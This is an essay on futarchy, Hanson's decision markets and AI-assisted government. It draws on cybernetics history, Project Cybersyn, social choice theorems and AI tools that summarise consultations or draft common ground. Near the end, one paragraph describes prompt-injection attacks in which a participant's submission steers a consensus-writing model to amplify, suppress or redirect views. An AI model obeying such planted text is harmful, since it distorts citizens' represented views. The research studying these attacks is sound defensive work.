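# Futarchy and AI-run government: turning citizens' goals into policy by mechanism

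## What is proposed, and where the idea came from

Futarchy is a proposed form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets choose the policies expected to raise it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the idea in the late 1990s. No country has tried it. Futarchy is one of a group of schemes in which citizens state what they want and a mechanism works out how to get it. The mechanism is a market in Hanson's version and an AI system in others.

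*Vote on values*, an online essay, complains that people vote for policies without knowing what those policies will do. It proposes that they vote on outcomes instead, while someone else works out which policies would achieve them. This division of labour has some appeal even before a mechanism is specified, and the case for it doesn't depend on looking down on voters. People who back a harmful policy out of ignorance suffer from it too, and would presumably have preferred the outcome they voted against. A car's navigation system splits the work in the same way, with the driver entering a destination and the program picking the roads. Government is harder because citizens disagree about the goals, and nobody can find out afterwards what a different policy would have done.

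### Two families, and two ways of using them

The market family builds on the prediction market, a market in contracts whose payout depends on a future event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains on Saturday and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 60 cents, one can read the price as the traders' collective forecast that the chance of rain is roughly 60%. Someone with better information who puts the chance at 75% expects to gain 15 cents on every contract she buys at that price, and her buying pushes the price up towards her own estimate. Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy* describes such a market as a standing offer to pay anyone who spots a bias in the price to correct it. A decision market is a set of these markets, one for each option, and someone chooses between the options by comparing the prices.

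In AI-run government, an AI system uses data to work out how to meet goals that people have set. It either makes public decisions itself or makes recommendations that officials normally follow. The term, as used here, covers systems ranging from software that ranks applications to the AI system that Albania gave the title of minister in 2025.

Proposals in both families can be advisory or binding. Suppose a town wants fewer road injuries and is considering a lower speed limit. It could run a market on next year's injuries with and without the change, or ask an AI system for an estimate. The use is advisory if councillors look at the number and then vote. It is binding if the limit drops automatically once the number crosses a threshold, unless someone intervenes. The distinction is not sharp, because a council that always follows the advice has made it binding in practice.

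### The governing machine

The idea of government by machine came first. In October 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, theologian and logician. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the review, that hardly any machines deserving the name of computer existed anywhere at the time, and certainly none in France.

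Dubarle's text, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, begins with machines that existed or might soon exist: a device that aims anti-aircraft guns by predicting where the pilot will be, a machine to run a postal cheque office, and a chess player. All of them collect data and turn it into a decision or a piece of knowledge. Dubarle asked whether a machine could also gather information on production and markets, allow for the average psychology of human beings, and calculate how a situation would probably develop, and whether a state could cover all its political decisions this way. He conceded that human affairs can be predicted only as probabilities, but the gun predictor already worked with probabilities. He turned to John von Neumann's theory of games for a way to choose actions. He treated politics as a game with many players and incomplete rules, in which the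 governing machine makes the state the best-informed player on every front. Everyone else then has to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state never has to use force.

Dubarle did not expect this soon, and one of his reasons still applies to any mechanism that forecasts human behaviour. People change the rules of the game as they react to results, sometimes fast enough to make the forecast wrong. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's election. Dubarle thought predictions could stay stable only if the mass of people were too unaware to react and skilled players exploited them, or if the population willingly left its decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that relied on deliberate injustice to give the masses a "statistical happiness". According to Triclot, the idea of a governing machine later lost its dystopian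 side and became one of the main French ideas of what a computer was for.

Wiener quoted the review at length in a book for general readers, but he thought the machine was far too crude to take control of anybody. He worried instead that one person or bloc would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that political leaders would adopt techniques as narrow as if a machine had conceived them. He also thought Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", his word for knowing which purposes to pursue. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions just as literally, and that one that can learn will not necessarily decide as we would have.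 He applied the point to bureaus, armies and corporations as well, so it is as much a problem for a market as for a computer.

Chile built the best-known early system. Salvador Allende, elected president in 1970, was bringing industry under state control faster than his officials could learn to manage it. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to running firms. Beer arrived in November. He and a Chilean team designed Project Cybersyn, which had four parts: a network of telex machines linking factories to the capital, a statistical program that looked for unusual changes in production figures, a simulator of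 the national economy, and a futuristic operations room where officials would view the results. A state company already had 400 telex machines in storage, which helped because Chile was short of foreign currency.

Cybersyn controlled less than people may assume, according to Shalizi (2022), *Project Cybersyn*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes on Medina's book and the technical papers behind it. The project had the use of one mainframe. Its program could flag a factory's numbers as normal or abnormal, but managers and officials had to find the remedy. Warnings came back too late to catch problems early, so busy managers had little reason to keep sending data. Shalizi found no sign that any decision-maker consulted the simulator. Graphic designers drew the operations room's charts by hand, as slides. Beer's design protected a factory's autonomy by giving it time to deal with a warning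 before the central office heard of it, but in practice the staff alerted both at the same time.

The telex network did prove useful, in a role nobody had planned. When truck owners struck in October 1972 to bring the economy to a halt, the government used it to find open roads and direct fuel and supplies. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Americas Quarterly describes the government guiding a fleet of 200 trucks into Santiago while 50,000 others blockaded the streets. Medina credits the network with helping the government survive. Shalizi agrees that it gained the government time, but notes that the strike ended in a political bargain that brought generals into the cabinet, and that the trucks were coordinated with no apparent help from the forecasting software. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project. As built, Cybersyn was an advisory system, and much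 of its advice arrived late. It never chose policies, so it provides little evidence about whether a computer can choose them well.

### Hanson's texts and his three premises

Hanson came to his version by considering what information is worth, as he recounts in *My Best Idea* (2026) on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In 1984 he left graduate school for Silicon Valley to do AI research, and on the side he worked with Xanadu, a project trying to build something like the World Wide Web before it existed. Towards the end of the decade he began writing about speculative markets as a way to pool what people know about public questions. In the mid-1990s, as a graduate student in social science at Caltech, he learned decision theory, in which information is valuable mainly because it might change a decision. By that standard, the most useful market is one that estimates what will follow from each available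 choice. He posted the idea on 25 April 1996.

A short article, "Decision Markets", followed in 1999 in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. One of its examples was estimating whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns would change the murder rate. A legislature could ignore such an estimate. Under the basic rule of Hanson's 2000 manifesto, however, a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise expected national welfare. The estimate comes from comparing the welfare traders expect if the policy passes with the welfare they expect if it does not, using bets that are called off if their stated condition is not met. Voters and their representatives still control how welfare is measured. Hanson thinks the result could be anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what speculators think would achieve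 it.

Hanson (2000) gave the full argument in a longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* He called the measure "GDP+", meaning national output plus whatever else the representatives chose to count, and worked through thirty-one design issues as an engineer would. Revised versions appeared in 2003 and 2007. The version scholars usually cite, Hanson (2013), *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, was published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* and covers thirty-three design issues. Throughout this work, Hanson asks why fellow economists would refuse policy advice from a market when they already recommend policies because statistical studies suggest that those policies raise GDP.

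The case for futarchy has three premises. The first is that democracies fail largely because they do not aggregate the information available to them. The second is that speculative markets are the best general institutions we know for aggregating it. The third is that people can tell, after the fact, which nations are rich and happy and which are poor and miserable.

The claim about democracy is probably the most disputed. Reasonably Polymorphic's review of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* describes all three claims as close to self-evident, but this one as the least obvious. Hanson's 2000 paper gives evidence on both sides. Only 29% of American adults could name their congressman, and policy on tariffs and immigration is often closer to public opinion than to expert advice. However, individual voters' errors partly cancel out in a large electorate, poorly informed people can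 take cues from parties they trust, and Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's research on decades of American polling found collective opinion to be stable, coherent and responsive to new information. Hanson uses the huge differences in growth between countries to suggest how much harm bad policy might do, but other explanations fit those differences just as well. A government may know which policy is better but be unable to commit to it, or to buy off the group that would lose. Hanson replies that futarchy could still be attractive in that case, provided it did not make the bigger problem much worse, because voters could adjust the part of the system they still control. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original promise.

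Some critics reject the ranking of institutions altogether. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *Cognitive Democracy* (Crooked Timber, 2012) that democracy is on average much better than either markets or hierarchies at solving complex collective problems. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in 2007 that values and beliefs cannot be separated cleanly enough for people to vote on values and bet on beliefs.

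The claim about markets has some evidence behind it. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* reports that betting markets came closer than major national polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, or about 76%, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales 6 times out of 8. Eight forecasts is a small sample, and the comparison with polls favors traders, because polls ask how people would vote today, while traders can read the polls and also consider what might change by November. Hanson conceded that no study had directly compared speculative markets with academic-style institutions such as expert committees, which he most wants to displace. I think the most important gap for futarchy is that these are all forecasts of what will happen, not estimates of what a policy would cause.

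The premise about measurement is the easiest to accept as Hanson states it. Frequent travellers can tell a prosperous country from a destitute one, and Hanson thinks GDP may already be a good enough measure, with happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment as possible additions. But a working futarchy would have to detect the effect of one law on one nation, which is far smaller than the gap between a prosperous nation and a destitute one.

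### From the Pentagon to the blockchain

The United States government came close to running an advisory market of this kind. In May 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for proposals on using markets to support decisions. Net Exchange, a San Diego firm, developed the Policy Analysis Market, and Hanson was one of the designers. Traders would have bought and sold contracts on the politics of several Middle Eastern countries, the welfare of the United States and specific current events. The designers planned for about 10,000 users.

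On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Byron Dorgan and Ron Wyden, held a press conference to denounce the Pentagon's prediction market project. The project's website had sample screens in the background, and a small corner of two of them listed some possible events: the assassination of Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack, and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. The senators said the market would let people trade on coups, assassinations and terrorist attacks, and Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon replied that markets often forecast better than experts do, but it announced the project's cancellation within a day. Some accounts wrongly date the cancellation to August, when John Poindexter, the head of the DARPA office responsible, left his job.

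Nobody found out whether the forecasts would have been accurate. The senators objected to the government letting people profit from killings, and a better record of accuracy would not have answered that objection.

The next serious interest came from people who did not need a legislature's permission to try futarchy. In August 2014, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed it for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that hold funds and make decisions through rules run on a blockchain. Buterin (2014), in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, thought a national version unlikely any time soon, partly because so much political disagreement is about values. A DAO has an easier problem because it can simply aim for a higher token price. In his design, the DAO issues new tokens each round, anyone may propose who should receive them, and traders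 pick the proposal they expect to do most for the token's price. At worst, a round's tokens go to someone who squanders them.

This made futarchy possible for a small group of programmers to try, but it removed most of the democratic half. Token holders do not need to debate what welfare is when the goal is a higher token price, and Buterin admitted that the result would look fairly similar to a profit-maximising corporation. Success in a DAO would therefore be evidence that the betting works, but it would not show whether a nation could agree on a goal.

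In April 2026, Hanson marked the thirtieth anniversary of his first post by writing on Overcoming Bias that decision markets were his best idea. He meant the one with the biggest expected impact, even if powerful AI arrives soon. He acknowledged that progress had been slow, because simple ideas need trials to find the messy details that make them work, and few organisations had been willing to run any. Decisions inside organisations, he wrote, are usually political. Some trials had begun only in the last few years.

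## Combining many citizens' preferences into one goal

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published two results about voting, one that supports majority rule and one that shows a problem with it. The first applies to questions that have a right answer. If voters judge independently and each is right slightly more than half the time, a majority of them is right more often than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer in 65% of cases, and 101 such voters in about 98%. The second result is that majority preferences can be inconsistent, with one majority preferring A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

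In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Strnad (2025) distinguishes information aggregation, in which voters share the aim of finding the correct answer, from preference aggregation, in which no answer is correct and voters push for what they want. Futarchy uses a market to aggregate information and a vote to aggregate preferences, so it relies on voting for the task for which results in voting theory are least encouraging. Hanson does have a reason to take factual questions away from voters. Strnad points out that Condorcet's jury theorem reverses if each voter is right less than half the time, and a large electorate is then almost sure to be wrong.

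Before any mechanism can pursue a goal on citizens' behalf, someone has to combine their many views into one ranking of outcomes. Traders in a decision market can't bet until they know what number will settle their bets, and an AI system choosing between policies needs some way to tell a better outcome from a worse one. An ordinary legislature can operate without a consistent goal. It may protect a forest in March and license a mine next to it in June, and nobody scores the two laws against a common standard. Combining views is difficult even with three voters who have stated theirs clearly, so asking more people, or asking them more carefully, does not remove the difficulty.

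### Three voters and no winner

Ana ranks growth first, then health, then the environment. Ben ranks health first, then the environment, then growth. Chloe ranks the environment first, then growth, then health. Growth beats health by two votes to one, because Ana and Chloe prefer it. Health beats the environment with the votes of Ana and Ben, and the environment beats growth with the votes of Ben and Chloe. The majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which every goal loses to another, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

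Whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result. If the first vote is between growth and health, growth wins and then loses to the environment. If the first vote is between health and the environment, growth is the final winner, and if it is between the environment and growth, health is. A machine instructed to pursue "what the majority wants" would have no definite goal in this case, because a majority prefers some other option to each of the three.

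### Arrow's theorem and the ways round it

One might hope that the fault lies with majority rule and that a cleverer rule would do better. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes deeper. He considered rules that take every voter's ranking of three or more options and return one collective ranking, and he asked for a rule with these properties:

- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever rankings the voters happen to hold.
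- **Consistency.** The collective ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- **Unanimity.** If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- **Independence.** The collective order of growth and health depends only on how voters order growth and health, and not on where they put the environment.
- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else thinks.

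No rule has all five. Every method in actual use therefore gives something up.

Majority rule works well when the options can be ordered along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favorite. Suppose three representatives disagree only about health's share of the welfare measure, and they want 10%, 30% and 60%. Then 30% beats any lower figure because the two who want at least 30% vote for it, and it beats any higher figure because the two who want at most 30% vote for it. But this approach doesn't meet the requirement that a voting rule work for every possible set of rankings. It fails for Ana, Ben and Chloe because nobody would rank the middle option on a line last, and each of their three goals is somebody's last choice.

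Scoring methods do not satisfy independence. Suppose a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Three of five representatives rank growth first, health second and the environment last, while the other two rank health first, growth second and the environment last. Growth gets 8 points, health 7 and the environment none. If those two representatives move growth to the bottom of their lists, growth falls to 6, health stays at 7 and the environment gets 2. Health now beats growth, even though every representative still ranks those two goals in the same order as before.

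Those two representatives may have put growth last only to make health win, without changing their minds about anything. Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, proved separately in the 1970s that this weakness is general. If a rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard's proof covers scored ballots as well as ranked ones. The theorem does not show how often misreporting would help, and doing it successfully usually takes a good guess about how everyone else will vote. Disputes along a single line are again an exception. If the middle figure wins, the representative who wants 10% gains nothing by claiming to want zero.

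A third way out is to ask how strongly people feel. Arrow allowed his rule to use only rankings. Adding up utilities, meaning numbers for how much each person gains or loses, removes that restriction, and ranking policies by their totals never produces a cycle. But the totals depend on a common scale for everyone's utility, which no ballot provides. Suppose Ana gains 3 units of utility from a policy and Ben loses 2, for a total of +1. If we measure Ben on a scale with units half the size, he loses 4 and the total is −1. Ben's choices, even among gambles, can't show which scale is right, because they are consistent with any zero point and any size of unit.

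Economists have tried to find the exchange rate by imagining an impartial observer who doesn't know whom she will turn out to be and ranks being Ana under one policy against being Ben under another. Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, rebuilt this argument rigorously and found that observers arrive at the same formula for society only if they all make such comparisons in the same way. In practice, then, somebody has to choose the exchange rate. For example, one formula Hanson suggests adds up the square root of each social group's share of output, and the square root determines how much a gain for a poor group counts relative to a gain for a rich one.

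### Voting on the weights

A welfare measure will normally have several parts, so the obvious procedure is to vote on their weights. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe now sit in the legislature and have 100 percentage points to divide between growth, health and the environment. Ana wants 60 for growth, Ben wants 60 for health and Chloe wants 60 for the environment, and each wants 20 for each of the other two. Given two formulas, each legislator prefers the one whose three weights differ from his or her ideal weights by fewer points in total.

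| Growth / health / environment | Ana's total | Ben's total | Chloe's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 / 33 / 33 | 52 | 54 | 54 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 50 / 20 / 30 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

Ana and Ben both prefer 40/40/20 to the nearly even split and can vote it through. Chloe then offers Ana 50/20/30, which they both prefer to 40/40/20. Ben, now badly off, proposes going back to the nearly even split, and Chloe agrees, so after three majority votes the legislature has returned to the split it started with.

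No other formula would end the argument. The weights add up to 100, so at least one is above 20. Two of the three representatives want exactly 20 for that item, and they can always find a formula that lowers it to 20 and brings them both closer to what they want. The representative in the middle won when the legislature had only one weight to settle, but here no representative is in the middle on every weight.

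Other wishes could produce a winner. If Ana wanted 60/20/20, Ben 50/26/24 and Chloe 40/35/25, Ben would be in the middle on every weight, and no formula could beat his in a majority vote. This assumes that each person judges a formula by adding up its differences from their favourite weights. If they judged it by straight-line distance instead, there would be no stable winner. For voters of that kind, Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a choice on several dimensions has a stable majority winner only if disagreements balance almost perfectly around it. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that without such a winner, someone who controls the agenda can use a series of majority votes to move the group from practically any starting point to any other.

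Hanson grants that cycling does not look like a big problem in real legislatures, but thinks voters' ignorance may be part of the reason. If so, futarchy might make cycling worse by informing voters better. He therefore leans towards large legislatures whose members serve staggered terms, and away from powerful presidents and proportional systems in which a coalition rules as a group. He also suggests that the democratic half of futarchy could be slower than today's parliaments, if values change more slowly than beliefs about policy. These arrangements would slow the cycle, which may be enough for a working government, but the formula in force would still depend partly on the order in which proposals happened to come up.

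### Can values and beliefs be combined separately?

Even if the legislature could agree on how to weigh everyone's gains and losses, the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs" would still rely on another assumption. A government would have to be able to combine people's values separately from their beliefs, then use the two results to choose policies that people want.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied groups whose members each choose by expected utility, weighting the value of every outcome by its probability. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose one option when every member expects to do better under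 another. They proved that a way of combining beliefs can meet these conditions only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one member's probabilities become the group's whatever the others think.

A mechanism that adds up citizens' payoffs and applies a single probability to them can reject a policy that every citizen wants. Suppose a policy gives citizen 1 a payoff of +2 if some state of the world S holds and −3 if it does not, and gives citizen 2 the reverse. Citizen 1 thinks S has an 80% chance, so she expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = +1. Citizen 2 thinks S has a 20% chance and also expects +1, so both want the policy. But their payoffs add up to −1 whether or not S holds. The expected total is therefore −1 whatever probability the mechanism uses, and it rejects the policy.

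In futarchy, the legislature fixes how payoffs count, and the market sets one price for everybody. Futarchy could reject a policy that would pass a referendum by two votes to none.

Adopting citizen 1's 80% as the official probability doesn't help by itself, because the two citizens' payoffs sum to −1 at any probability. If the mechanism also gives her payoffs a weight of 0.8 and citizen 2's a weight of 0.2, the expected total rises to +0.4 and the policy passes. In this example, the mechanism approves what both citizens want only if it heavily favors the same citizen's beliefs and payoffs. This gives some intuition for why dictators appear in the theorem.

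Rejecting the policy may not be a mistake. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argued that agreement of this kind carries no weight. His example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing, Westernised neighbour. Some people in the poor country welcome the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that it will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest value that way of life and expect it to survive, because they think the neighbour's businessmen will take no interest in so small a place and the bridge will only add some convenience. Everybody wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it. Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build, because a preference counts only through the reasons behind it and these reasons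 contradict each other.

The two citizens fit his description. Citizen 1 wants the policy only if the chance of S is above 60%, and citizen 2 only if it is below 40%, so they could not both want it if they agreed on the probability. In either state one gains 2 and the other loses 3, so the policy amounts to a bet between them with a fee. They would both expect to do better by betting 2.5 against each other at even odds and leaving the law unchanged.

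This defends futarchy well as a way of calculating welfare, but less well as a form of government. Futarchy's rule would reject the bridge, but Mongin drew no conclusion against it, because conflicting reasons leave an outside observer with no answer either way. He also separated the Pareto principle, which is about preferences, from democratic sovereignty, the idea that what citizens unanimously decide should be done. He thought spurious agreement was probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not serious enough to call it into question. In *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher Broome (1991) made a similar division. He called the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to the general good. He thought one should link either preferences to what ought to come about, as democracy does, or each person's good to the general good. If a market overruled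 a unanimous vote, a citizen could therefore reasonably object on democratic grounds.

It is hard to judge how often this would happen. Mongin showed that, on the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, two people who assign different probabilities and disagree about which of two outcomes is better will be spuriously unanimous about infinitely many possible choices. But perhaps few of those choices would ever reach a legislature.

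He also considered a compromise: respecting unanimous preferences only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. This avoids the impossibility, but he found that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose one ball in twenty in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately, and put it back. An observer then asks each of them for the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. Someone who drew white will say 5%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 5%, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even. But an observer who averages their answers will put the chance at 5%.

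The error depends on the two people not hearing each other's estimates. Once they do, each can work out what the other saw and correct their own estimate. This favours betting, or at least counts against polling, because a market price is public and gives traders some chance to learn in this way, although they learn much less from a price than from a direct exchange of estimates. Mongin suspected that in more complicated cases no fixed number of exchanges would always be enough.

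Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, later showed that a group can follow expected utility and revise its beliefs correctly as evidence arrives if it requires only a minimal form of the Pareto principle. If the rule for combining members' views also varies smoothly with those views, it must combine values by weighted addition and beliefs by weighted multiplication. Suppose one member gives an event a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) and another gives it 50% (odds of 1 to 1). With equal weights, the group takes the square root of 9 × 1, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The ordinary average would be 70%. If new evidence then doubles each member's odds, multiplying also doubles the group's odds, to 6 to 1, while averaging the members' new percentages raises the group's odds by a little less than double. A group that follows Dietrich's rule will still sometimes overrule all its members.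 With equal weights on the payoffs, for example, it would turn down the policy that citizens 1 and 2 both want.

### Cowen's objection, and what falls to the legislature

Everything so far assumes that each citizen's values and beliefs are separate to begin with. Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, denied this in his 2007 objection. He added that he would bet against futarchy succeeding even if a country had adopted it.

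When citizens vote on the welfare measure, their values can be hard to separate from their beliefs. Someone who wants the measure to give factory jobs a heavy weight may care about the jobs themselves, or she may believe that towns without factories fall apart. In the second case, she is putting a belief about towns into the formula. The market can't correct that belief, because traders are paid according to the formula even if the belief behind it is wrong.

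Values also affect the bets. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance of a flood, but a dollar will be worth one and a half times as much to her afterwards, when she has a house to repair. She will pay up to 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the flood comes. Another trader, for whom a dollar is worth the same either way, will pay the same if he thinks the chance is 60%. The price alone therefore can't show how likely a trader thinks the flood is. Mongin sets this complication aside, and Hanson acknowledges in a footnote that reading prices as probabilities neglects it. Hanson would ideally have the definition of welfare correct for a related distortion, the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, but then the formula meant to hold citizens' values would also be correcting a problem in the betting.

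Hanson's design addresses the voting half of Cowen's objection by letting citizens elect representatives to formally define and manage the measure, so that citizens need not vote on the formula themselves. Representatives have time to ask why someone wants factory jobs in the formula, and whether she would still want them there if the towns did fine without them. They can bargain, hear evidence and change their minds. Electing them also avoids putting questions on the ballot that few people could answer, such as whether health should count for 33% or 40% of national welfare. Hanson would also allow a more direct form of democracy to define the measure, but a country that chose it would lose these advantages.

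It doesn't get rid of the cycles. Hanson expects representatives to build the measure gradually, starting from something like GDP. Supporters of a change would point to real or imagined choices where the new definition seems to do better, opponents would point to choices where the old one does, and the legislature would decide which errors to accept. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but if the legislature decides by majority vote, its decisions can cycle just as Ana, Ben and Chloe's did.

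In a variation that Hanson credits to Peter McCluskey, juries or the legislature would decide a random sample of hypothetical choices between national outcomes. The official formula would be the one speculators expected to contradict the fewest of those decisions. Much of the work of writing the formula would then become forecasting. But if Ana, Ben and Chloe decide by majority vote using their original rankings, any consistent formula must contradict at least one of their three decisions.

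A policy could also pass because it raises welfare as defined this year, yet look harmful under next year's definition. To protect against blunders in the formula, Hanson would veto any proposal if prices in a second market clearly indicated that it would lower welfare as the legislature will define it after some delay, perhaps a year. If the formula kept cycling through the same definitions, the veto would block policies whose only fault was bad timing, and traders would have to spend some effort forecasting coalitions.

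Representatives could also use the measure to secure policies they want for their own sake. Hanson's example is a term that takes a large positive value if the government builds a particular road and zero otherwise. Speculators would then have to agree that the road raises national welfare. He would let courts strike down formulas rigged like this, much as they stop tax laws from singling out one person, and otherwise rely on the public to find them scandalous. At worst, he says, the result would resemble ordinary democracy. Judges would find it hard to decide which formulas are rigged, because he also allows the measure to count some actions as good or bad in themselves. The same rule could stop the representatives of citizens 1 and 2 from writing in the policy that both citizens wanted and the market rejected.

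Equality is another worry. A critic named Suri objected that everyone may have the same vote on values, but some people can bet far more than others on how to achieve them. Hanson replies in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that this treats voting as if it were the whole democratic system. That is a fair point about existing democracies, where money and connections have a lot of influence between elections. It applies just as well to futarchy's legislature, where anyone with an interest in the weights would have good reason to lobby over them.

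The law professor Michael Abramowicz raised the broader concern, in a debate with Hanson, that the legislature might define the measure badly. Hanson acknowledged the danger but argued that democracies already make enormous errors about what their policies will do. Abramowicz thought nobody could tell in advance which kind of error would be worse. Hanson's *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* describes the scheme Abramowicz prefers, in which markets predict whether people will approve of a decision when they look back on it. No legislature then has to agree on weights beforehand. The people looking back would still have to reach a collective verdict, and if they were choosing among three or more options, they could be in the same position as Ana, Ben and Chloe.

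## Using AI to find out what citizens want

Whoever sets the goal, whether a legislature in advance or citizens in retrospect, needs to know what people care about. People reveal little of this by voting for a party and much more by answering questions in their own words, but somebody has to read those answers.

The British government now uses an AI tool called Consult to help read responses to public consultations. In early 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, called for evidence. Its *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* reports over 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, according to the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg, and experts needed another 22 hours to check the results. Officials had first used the tool on a Scottish Government consultation, the UK's technology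 department (DSIT) announced in May 2025 in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*.

Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool because it has two chances to be right whenever the experts disagree. If it matched the experts every time they agreed, it could reach 83% by matching either group in about six out of ten of the remaining cases. The experts' disagreement also means that sorting opinions takes a good deal of judgement, so officials have no firm standard for judging the tool's accuracy.

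A model that summarizes many opinions may represent the unusual ones least well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 300 opinions on each of ten questions and found that every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap was 34 times as large as when the researchers picked the "minority" at random. A random split should produce almost no gap, so the ratio is good evidence of a systematic bias, but it doesn't show that the bias is large.

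Language models have also made it easy to write many responses. Campaigns have long sent form letters, but officials can spot the identical wording and treat the letters as one campaign. A campaigner with a language model can turn one opinion into 5,000 letters that share no sentence, which would make up a tenth of a consultation the size of the water commission's. Cruder methods have already produced fake responses on a larger scale. The US telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments about net neutrality in 2017, and the New York attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

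Identity checks would help, though they would deter some honest contributors. Officials can also ignore the counts and consider only the arguments in a consultation, since the number of people who send an argument doesn't affect how good it is. But then they wouldn't learn how many people want what, which they need to know to set the weights in a welfare measure.

A single submission can do damage too, if its author writes it to steer the model that reads it. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied such attacks, known as prompt injections, on models that write consensus statements. An attacker may try to amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus. Organisers who recruit the participants themselves avoid most of the flood of submissions, but a participant could still submit a prompt injection.

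### Drafting common ground

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described a system built at Google DeepMind that writes statements a divided group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would agree.

Suppose the question is whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each of about five people privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and usually a reason. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second model, the "personalized reward model", uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The program then holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the drafts that do best. It counts the votes by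 the Schulze method, which can pick a winner even when majorities run in a circle and which stops near-identical drafts from splitting their supporters' vote. (The method gives up Arrow's independence condition.)

The participants then rank the drafts themselves and criticize the winner in writing. The models use the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system.

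The original experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for statements that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

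The machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, so exposure to other views can't explain the change. But groups converged similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the change may be due to private mediation and not specifically to AI.

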